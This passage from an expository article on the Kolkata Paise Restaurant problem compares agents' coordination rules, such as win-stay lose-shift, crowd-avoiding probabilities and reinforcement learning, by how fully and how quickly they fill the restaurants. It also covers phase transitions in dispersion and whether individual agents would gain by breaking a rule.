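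Biswas and colleagues conclude that agents who decide for themselves can perhaps never reach full utilization in finite time as N goes to infinity. This includes agents using win-stay, lose-shift, because the time they need grows as ln N, which has no upper limit. But ln N grows so slowly that this hardly matters in practice, since even a billion labourers would need only about three weeks.

### Conditional loyalty

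In *Matching buyers and sellers* (2005), the economist Massimo De Francesco used nearly the same rule to explain why customers stay loyal to one shop when all shops sell the same good at the same price. In his model, n sellers can each serve the same number of buyers, and their total capacity equals the number of buyers. Buyers learn only whether they themselves were served. Those who were served return to the same seller, and those who were turned away go to a seller they have never tried. He calls this a norm of conditional loyalty.

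If everyone follows this rule, all buyers are certain to be served after a finite number of rounds. For example, when each seller has room for one buyer, a seller that has had a customer always has one, because the buyer it serves comes back. A buyer who has been turned away by N − 1 sellers therefore knows that the other N − 1 buyers are at those sellers and that the remaining seller is free, so nobody can be turned away more than N − 1 times.

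De Francesco also gives the longest possible wait before everyone is served. With one place per seller, his formula reduces to (N − 1)² days, which is one day for two agents, 81 days for ten, and about 2,700 years for 1,000. He constructs a sequence of draws that takes the full time, but it requires a very particular run of unlucky draws, and the typical wait is far shorter.

He then asks whether buyers have a reason to follow the norm. Buyers who expect their latest experience with each seller to repeat itself will follow it automatically. For fully rational buyers, he proves that the norm is an equilibrium when there are two sellers. A buyer turned away by seller 1 can infer that enough other buyers went there to fill it, so seller 2 must have room. If everyone else follows the norm, this buyer is certain to be served at seller 2. If it returned to seller 1, its chance would be m/(m + 2),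 where m is the number of buyers, which is one half when there are two buyers.

For more than two sellers, the result remains a conjecture, though De Francesco mentions a proof for three buyers and three sellers. He also describes supporting simulations by Goldman, Kraus and Shehory (2004), who ran a simulated market under many combinations of strategies and checked whether any participant would gain by changing only its own strategy. The buyers' strategy of staying when served and switching when turned away was part of what they call an "experimental equilibrium".

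### What it costs to settle down

De Francesco (2021) later pointed out that the earlier result was limited to sellers with equal, given prices. Ranked restaurants break that condition in a different way, because they charge the same price for meals that differ in quality.

The drawback is inequality, which a rotation would avoid. Random draws in the first few days decide which agent always eats at the best restaurant and which always eats at the worst.

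Ranking also gives patient agents a reason to break the rule. Suppose that two agents have settled at restaurants with meals worth 3 and 2, and that the agent with the better meal follows win-stay, lose-shift. If the other agent joins it for a day, one of them loses the draw:

- If the regular customer loses, it moves to the worse restaurant, as its rule requires, and the intruder has the better meal from then on.
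- If the intruder loses, it misses one lunch and goes back to its old restaurant, which is still free.

With a discount factor of δ, staying put is worth 2/(1 − δ) and intruding is worth (1.5 + δ)/(1 − δ), so intruding is better when δ is above 0.5. For the agent at the worst of many restaurants, the threshold is 2 − u_1/u_N. If the best meal is worth only 10% more than the worst, an agent with a δ above 0.9 would still intrude. Labourers who expect to be working in the same place next week probably have a δ higher than that.

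This is consistent with the earlier result that an efficient assignment is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the other agents stay where they are. An intruder who met a regular customer who always stayed would expect a payoff of 1.5 a day and would soon give up. Agents who shift after a loss are easier to push out, although shifting also allowed them to spread over the restaurants.

De Francesco's buyers never face this temptation, because the goods are identical and he assumes that buyers care only about the current round. In the restaurant game, win-stay, lose-shift convincingly describes self-interested behaviour only when meals are nearly equal or agents think little about the future. If agents are patient and the meals differ, some will keep trying for better restaurants, and each attempt, successful or not, leaves a restaurant empty for the day.

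### Learning from more than one day

Win-stay, lose-shift relies on a single result. In reinforcement learning, agents keep a running score for each option and gradually favour those that have worked well, so an agent who has eaten at the same restaurant for weeks would not abandon it after one bad day.

Anindya S. Chakrabarti, an economist who helped introduce the restaurant game, studied such rules with Diptesh Ghosh. Their paper, *Emergence of anti-coordination through reinforcement learning in generalized minority games*, replaces the restaurants with computer servers. Each server can process one task at a time, and agents know only what happened to their own past requests. When several agents send their tasks to one server, other servers stand idle. The paper proposes rules based on reinforcement that make this happen less often.

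They also prove that many rules under which agents combine information about each other's strategies lead, in the long run, to agents choosing servers uniformly at random. This is probably because agents who adjust to each other's probabilities become more alike, when they need to become different in order to spread out. An agent's own successes are useful for this because no other agent has the same ones.

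In *Emergence of Distributed Coordination in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2017) give agents limited knowledge about their competitors and combine it with reinforcement. They report that this increases utilization substantially. Their finding is compatible with the negative result, which concerns only a particular class of rules based on other agents' strategies.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe minority-game agents who react so strongly to each change in their scores that a large part of the population responds to chance and moves together. Agents can avoid this if those who lost switch sides only with a small probability. They then need to know only whether they won, but they must set the probability according to the size of the population. In the restaurant game, hungry agents who can see the empty restaurants need no such adjustment. They can all move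 at once because they have many places to go instead of only one other side.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports mixed results for newer methods in the minority game. Agents that use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, can reach the best possible coordination in some set-ups. The survey attributes a failure to coordinate to agents that consider only their own actions and so lack the information they need. But it also describes agents that coordinate by adjusting the probabilities of their choices based on past payoffs alone, so learning from private results can work, though not under every learning rule.

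### Human players

*The Saga of KPR* describes an experiment in which people played the restaurant game for money. The experimenters, a team of economists and physicists in India, wanted to know whether players would move towards the efficient outcome, whether experience and feedback would help them, and which learning models described their choices. They also planned to look for outside mechanisms that could improve coordination.

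Information and experience made no significant difference, but players who had just gone from failure to success were significantly less likely to change their choice in the next round. This resembles the first half of win-stay, lose-shift. Under the strict rule, however, a successful player never moves and an unsuccessful one always does. That fits neither the participants who never moved nor the restless ones, whom the experimenters call "noise traders", after investors who buy and sell without good reason.

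Utilization depends on how common each habit is, and players who choose at random every day lower it much more than players who never move. If half the players always return to the restaurant they chose at random on the first day, and the other half follow win-stay, lose-shift with full knowledge of the empty restaurants, utilization still rises to 89%. The only lasting losses occur where two or more of the players who never move started at the same restaurant. If half the players instead choose at random every day, utilization cannot exceed 70%, the level for a dining club with half the population, whatever the others do.

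The article does not report the number of participants, the share of each type, or the utilization, so readers cannot compare the players with the simulated rules in detail. It states only that the results do not exactly match earlier simulations, and calls for more experiments.

The article describes a laboratory experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues on a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, in which groups that started near one of them tended to stay near it for the whole session. Diners have to make different choices from one another, not similar ones as in that game. But if early luck has a similarly lasting effect in the restaurant game, players should settle into unequal places, much as win-stay, lose-shift predicts, and those who drew a good restaurant in the first rounds should still be eating there at the end.

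## Rules based on the size of past crowds

Agents can also use the public record of how many people went to each restaurant the day before. With one simple rule, they fill about 80% of the restaurants within about a week. But several obvious ways of using the same record are no better than random choice, and some are much worse.

### Following and avoiding crowds

Chakrabarti and colleagues tried a rule under which agents follow the crowd. Each agent goes to restaurant k tomorrow with probability

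p_k = (q_k + r) / (N(1 + r)),

where q_k is the number of agents who went there today and r is a positive number that sets how much chance matters. In other words, an agent copies the choice of a randomly picked member of the population with probability 1/(1 + r), and otherwise picks a restaurant at random.

When r is very large, nearly everyone chooses at random and utilization is 63%. Utilization falls as r decreases. For a large population, the calculated utilization is about 58% when r is 1 and 31% when r is 0.1. If r were zero, agents would only copy one another, so a restaurant that was empty one day would stay empty for ever. After about 2N days, everyone would be at the same restaurant. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that when r is close to zero, the frequency of a crowd is inversely proportional to its size, so a crowd of 20 occurs half as often as a crowd of ten.

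Their opposite rule replaces p_k with 1 − p_k to make agents avoid crowds. Utilization is then 63% for any r, and they conclude that avoiding crowds does not improve on random choice. However, this formula barely discourages agents from choosing crowded restaurants. With 1,000 agents and r close to zero, a restaurant that had five visitors today has a p_k of about 0.005, so an agent is only 0.5% less likely to go there tomorrow than to a restaurant that was empty today.

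Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits*, studied a rule that can make agents avoid crowds much more strongly. If all restaurants are equally good, an agent goes to restaurant k with a probability proportional to

exp(−n_k/T),

where n_k is yesterday's crowd there and T measures the noise in the agents' choices. A very large T gives random choice. As T approaches zero, agents go only to restaurants that nobody visited the day before.

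This extreme version is worse than random choice. If a share f of the restaurants had visitors yesterday, all N agents squeeze into the other N(1 − f) today, with an average of 1/(1 − f) agents in each. In the long run, therefore,

f = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−1/(1−f))),

which gives f ≈ 0.46. Simulations with 1,000 agents gave the same figure. Agents who ate alone yesterday abandon their restaurants along with everyone else, so all of yesterday's restaurants stand empty.

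No value of T can raise utilization above 63% in a large population. Under all three rules, an agent's probabilities depend on the public record but not on where that agent ate. All agents therefore choose independently with the same probabilities each day, and utilization is then highest when every restaurant is equally likely to be chosen. To spread out more evenly, agents have to respond differently to the same record.

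### One agent stays, on average

In their 2010 article, Ghosh and colleagues introduced a rule that bases an agent's choice on how many agents visited its restaurant the day before. An agent who was one of n visitors returns with probability 1/n. Otherwise, it picks one of the other N − 1 restaurants at random. The rule is the same whether or not the agent ate.

Each agent in a crowd of n returns to the same restaurant with probability 1/n, so an agent who was alone always returns. On average, one agent returns and n − 1 leave, which is also the number who missed lunch.

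Utilization settles at about 80%. Ghosh and colleagues explain this with an approximate calculation that ignores crowds of three or more. Let a_0, a_1 and a_2 be the shares of restaurants with no visitors, one and two. Since there are as many agents as restaurants, a_0 must equal a_2. On average, one agent leaves each pair, so the number of moving agents is a_2 per restaurant. A share a_0 of them land on restaurants that were empty, which reduces the number of empty restaurants by a_0·a_2. But both members of a pair leave a quarter of the time, which empties a_2/4 restaurants, although moving agents fill a share a_2 of these. The gains and losses balance when

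a_0·a_2 = (a_2/4)(1 − a_2).

With a_0 = a_2, this gives 0.2 for both, so a_1 is 0.6 and utilization is 0.8. Including the larger crowds and solving the equations numerically gives a utilization of 79.6%. About 62% of restaurants have one visitor, 16% have two, 2% have three or more and 20% have none. By the same calculation, agents who start at random fill 63% of the restaurants on the first day, 70% on the second, 73% on the third and 76% on the fifth.

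The improvement comes mainly from lone diners returning to the same restaurant. Sinha and Chakrabarti simulated agents who return if they were alone but leave any crowd with probability 0.95, and utilization was still about 69%. Agents who avoid crowds slightly more strictly, but also leave restaurants they had to themselves, reach only 46%.

### Why the last fifth stays empty

Once every agent is alone at a restaurant, nobody moves again. An efficient assignment is therefore an absorbing state of this rule, but a large population practically never reaches one.

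Suppose 1,000 agents are as close to it as possible, with one pair, one empty restaurant and everyone else alone. Each member of the pair leaves with probability 1/2:

- With probability 1/4, both stay, and there is still one pair.
- With probability 1/2, one leaves. It almost certainly lands on somebody who was eating alone, so there is again one pair.
- With probability 1/4, both leave. They almost certainly disturb two different agents, so there are now two pairs and two empty restaurants.

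The average number of pairs the next day is 1.25. The agents reach an efficient assignment only if exactly one member of the pair leaves and finds the one empty restaurant, and the chance of this is about one in 2,000. The number of pairs therefore usually grows by about a quarter a day until utilization falls to about 80%, when there are enough empty restaurants to absorb the agents who move.

The number of pairs grows only because both agents sometimes leave. In *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion*, Zeng and Alpern (2026) consider a different remedy. They simulated agents who walk at random between neighbouring places until each has a place to itself. They then let a lone agent claim its place and turn away later arrivals, as some animals defend a territory. This greatly shortened the time the agents needed, by a larger proportion on larger networks. When agents on a line of 100 places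 also shared a preferred direction of movement, the time fell by more than 99%.

### How many agents can settle

Even without such territories, agents settle quickly if there are enough spare restaurants. *Phase transitions in crowd dynamics of resource allocation* (Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues, 2011) simulated a million equally good restaurants and varied the number of agents per restaurant, L. When L was below about 0.75, the crowds disappeared and everyone stopped moving. Above that value, some agents kept moving, even when there were enough restaurants for everyone.

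Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition. Cooling water by a degree usually just makes it colder, but at 0°C it turns to ice. Here L corresponds to temperature, and its critical value separates a frozen phase, in which all agents have settled, from an active phase, in which they never do.

One can find the critical value by following a single pair, as before. Let v be the probability that each of its members leaves. Both stay with probability (1 − v)². On average, 2v agents leave, and each of them has a chance L of landing on an agent who was alone. The expected number of pairs the next day is therefore

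(1 − v)² + 2vL.

If this is below 1, disturbances die out. If it is above 1, they grow. The dividing line is

L = 1 − v/2.

Under the rule with probability 1/n, v is 1/2, so the critical value is 3/4. The simulations gave 0.7502.

Just above the critical value, L = 0.75, the share of restaurants with a crowd is proportional to (L − 0.75)^0.98, so it grows almost linearly. Near the critical value, the time the population takes to settle into its long-run behaviour is inversely proportional to the distance from that value (with an exponent of 1.00). At the critical value, this time grows as the square root of the number of restaurants.

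If agents on a square grid can move only to one of the four neighbouring restaurants, the critical value rises to about 0.88, and the exponent for the crowded restaurants falls to 0.68. On a line, the critical value is 1, so agents can settle at any density up to one agent per restaurant.

### Patience

In a second model, Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues let agents stay in a crowd with a fixed probability p, whatever its size. They call p the agents' patience. The probability of leaving is then v = 1 − p, and the critical density is

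L = (1 + p)/2.

Agents who always leave a crowd immediately can settle only if there are at least about two restaurants per agent. More patient agents can settle with fewer restaurants per agent.

Suppose there are 0.6 agents per restaurant and a few restaurants hold two agents each. If agents always leave a crowd, the number of these pairs grows by 20% a day. If they leave with probability 0.4, it shrinks by 16% a day, and if they leave with probability 0.1, it shrinks by only 7%. The population settles fastest when the probability of leaving, p, equals L, the fraction of restaurants that would be empty if no agents shared one (0.4 here). A higher p slows settling. Physicists who study crowds call this the "faster-is-slower" effect, because people who hurry can hold each other up.

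In *Dispersion processes*, Cooper, McDowell and colleagues (2017) later proved results about the same process, with particles moving on a network in which every point is connected to every other. A particle stays put while it is alone. If the particles number clearly less than half the n places, they almost certainly settle in a time at most proportional to log n. The time grows exponentially with n if they number clearly more than half. When particles leave crowds only some of the time, this threshold of one half rises, following the formula L = 1 − v/2.

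De Ambroggio, Makai and Panagiotou (2023) confirmed in *Dispersion on the Complete Graph* that the time grows as √n at the threshold. *Limit Laws for Critical Dispersion on Complete Graphs* gives the average as about 2.1√n, or about 2,100 days with a million restaurants and 500,000 agents. Results by De Ambroggio, Makai and colleagues (2024) also show that the transition is sharp, since adding 3,000 agents (0.6%) raises the average to about 59 billion days, or 160 million years.

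### Nearly full utilization, very slowly

In the standard game, L is 1, which is above the critical density for every positive v. A large population therefore cannot settle as long as agents sometimes leave crowds, however patient they are. But fewer restaurants stand empty when agents are more patient.

Sinha and Chakrabarti studied two rules for returning to a restaurant, with as many agents as restaurants. In the first, an agent returns to a restaurant that had n visitors with probability n^(−α), so α = 1 gives the original crowd-avoiding rule and a smaller α makes agents more likely to return. In the second, an agent who was in a crowd of any size returns with probability p.

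Utilization approaches 1 as α approaches 0 or p approaches 1. When agents can move to any restaurant, the share of empty restaurants falls as α^0.80 or (1 − p)^0.80, and the time to settle grows as α^(−1.18) or (1 − p)^(−1.18). On a three-dimensional grid, these exponents are 0.87 and −1.11, and on a two-dimensional grid they are 1.0 and −1.05.

At the limit itself, where α is exactly 0, nobody ever moves, and utilization stays at its first-day level of 63%. Sinha and Chakrabarti therefore write the critical values as 0₊ and 1₋, meaning that the parameters can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but must not reach them. They describe this transition as qualitatively different from the earlier one, although the earlier formula also gives p = 1 as the critical patience when L is 1.

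The exponent probably rises from 0.80 to 1 close to the limit. When crowds are rare, moving agents fill about 2v·a_2·a_0 empty restaurants a day, while departing pairs create v²·a_2 new ones. The two balance when a_0 = v/2, so the share of empty restaurants should eventually fall in direct proportion to v. The relation is less steep for larger values of v. In a more exact version of this calculation, about 3.2% of restaurants are empty when α is 0.1 and 20% when α is 1, and a power law fitted to those two points would have an exponent of 0.80.

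Agents who leave crowds with a probability of 0.1 can reach a utilization of about 95%, but from a random start they need roughly five months to come within one percentage point of that level. A labourer might reasonably prefer the original rule, which reaches 80% within about a week.

### How fast agents can do better

Biswas and colleagues tested the original rule for populations of 100 to 51,200 agents. At every size they tested, it settled in about eight days, with utilization of about 80%. They suggest that agents who remember only yesterday's crowd at their own restaurant may not be able to do better in a time that does not grow with N.

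This limit is too low. With a smaller α, the same kind of agent reaches a higher utilization. This takes longer, but the time still does not depend on N. Even agents who know only whether they ate reach 86% utilization by the fifth day if they follow win-stay, lose-shift. Finding places for the last few agents, however, takes longer as N grows.

In the greedy version of the rule, yesterday's successful diner always returns. A visited restaurant therefore never becomes empty, so the number of empty restaurants cannot rise and everyone eventually eats. Biswas and colleagues derive their figure of eN days for this rule from the 1/e chance that a restaurant has exactly one visitor under random choice. That argument does not describe the end of the search, when most restaurants have one visitor. With k restaurants still empty, about k agents are hungry. Each leaves with probability 1/2 and finds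 an empty restaurant with probability k/N, so on average k²/(2N) of them succeed each day. Adding up the waiting times gives an average of about 3.3N days. The median is 2.7N, close to eN.

Hungry agents who always left would need only half as long. Staying helps when an agent might otherwise leave a restaurant at the same time as its rival, but not when the rival is certain to stay.

### A faster rule for two restaurants

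In the minority game, agents can use crowd sizes to coordinate much faster. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) considers 2M + 1 agents who choose between two restaurants. Agents in the smaller group stay with their choice. If the larger group has M + 1 + Δ members, each switches with a probability of about Δ/M.

About Δ agents then switch. If exactly Δ did, the split would be as even as possible, but the actual number typically differs from Δ by about √Δ, so the next day's imbalance is about √Δ. With a million agents, a random start gives a Δ of about 500, which falls to about 22, then 5, then 2. The number of days needed to reach a nearly even split grows only as log log N.

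Rules based on past crowd sizes cannot work this quickly in the restaurant game. The minority game only needs the right number of agents to switch, no matter which ones, while the restaurant game needs every hungry agent to find a separate place. Even when all the hungry agents choose among the empty restaurants, about 37% of them miss out each day, so the number of days needed grows as log N.

Dhar and colleagues also outline a restaurant version that achieves this and lets agents take turns. An agent who ate moves up one rank the next day. An agent who went hungry picks a restaurant that was empty and goes to the one ranked just above it. This is win-stay, lose-shift with every place moving up one rank a day, so 1,000 agents again need about 7.5 days on average. The rule uses only yesterday's crowd sizes, although Biswas and colleagues describe such rules as requiring those of all past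 days.

The table compares the main rules for 1,000 agents.

| Rule | Information an agent uses | Utilization | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 63% | None |
| Best restaurant after a meal, random otherwise | Own result | 43% | About a week |
| One return after a meal, then random | Own result and the empty restaurants | 77% | About ten days |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Own result and the empty restaurants | 100% | 7.5 days |
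| Win-stay, lose-shift without the record | Own result | 100% | 4.5 years |
| Win-stay, lose-shift with rotation | Own result, ranks and the empty restaurants | 100% | 7.5 days |
| Follow the crowd (r = 1) | All crowds | 58% | About a week |
| Avoid every restaurant that had visitors | The empty restaurants | 46% | About a week |
| Return with probability 1/n | Crowd at own restaurant | 80% | About 8 days |
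| Leave any crowd with probability 0.1 | Crowd at own restaurant | 95% | Several months |
| Return with probability 1/n, but always after a meal | Own result and crowd at own restaurant | 100% | About 9 years |

### Whether one agent would follow the rule

The figures in the table assume that everyone follows the same rule, even if an agent would gain by breaking it. Dhar and colleagues addressed this in the minority game by adjusting the probability of switching so that an agent in the larger group does equally well by staying or switching. When Δ is 1, for example, an average of 1.15 agents should switch. They found no such probability when the split is already as even as possible.

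The crowd-avoiding rule for restaurants fails this test. Suppose all meals are equally good and everyone else returns with probability 1/n. Once utilization has settled, each restaurant gets an average of 0.2 newcomers a day. An agent who was in a pair yesterday then has these chances of eating today:

| Choice | Chance of a meal |
|---|---|
| Stay | 69% |
| Go to another restaurant at random | 57% |
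| Go to a restaurant that was empty yesterday | 90% |

Under the rule, the agent chooses between the first two options with equal probability. Staying is clearly better, because the agent's rival leaves half the time and the agent may soon have the restaurant to itself. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues likewise observe that waiting can be rational for an agent who expects others to leave. An agent who never moved would eat on about 83% of days, compared with 80% for the others. But if nobody moved, utilization would stay at 63%.

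An agent who consults the public record can do better still, eating on 90% of days while the others eat on 80%. If it was alone yesterday, it has a 90% chance of eating when it returns to the same restaurant. If it was in a crowd, it has the same chance at a restaurant that was empty.

This second way of breaking the rule would help everyone if it spread. Agents in crowds would move only to empty restaurants, so they would never disturb anyone who was alone, and the number of agents still moving would shrink by about a fifth each day. Eventually, only two agents would still be moving. Each day they would both go to the one empty restaurant, leaving empty the one they had shared the day before, so all but one of the agents would eat.

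Even then, an agent in a crowd could gain by staying, because all its rivals would leave and nobody new would come. If the agent who won the meal in each crowd stayed and the others left, the rule would become win-stay, lose-shift. When meals are equally good, no agent can raise its chance of eating the next day by breaking that rule. An agent who ate is certain to eat again by staying. An agent who went hungry has at least a 63% chance of eating at an empty restaurant, compared with at most 50% at a restaurant where the previous day's winner returns.
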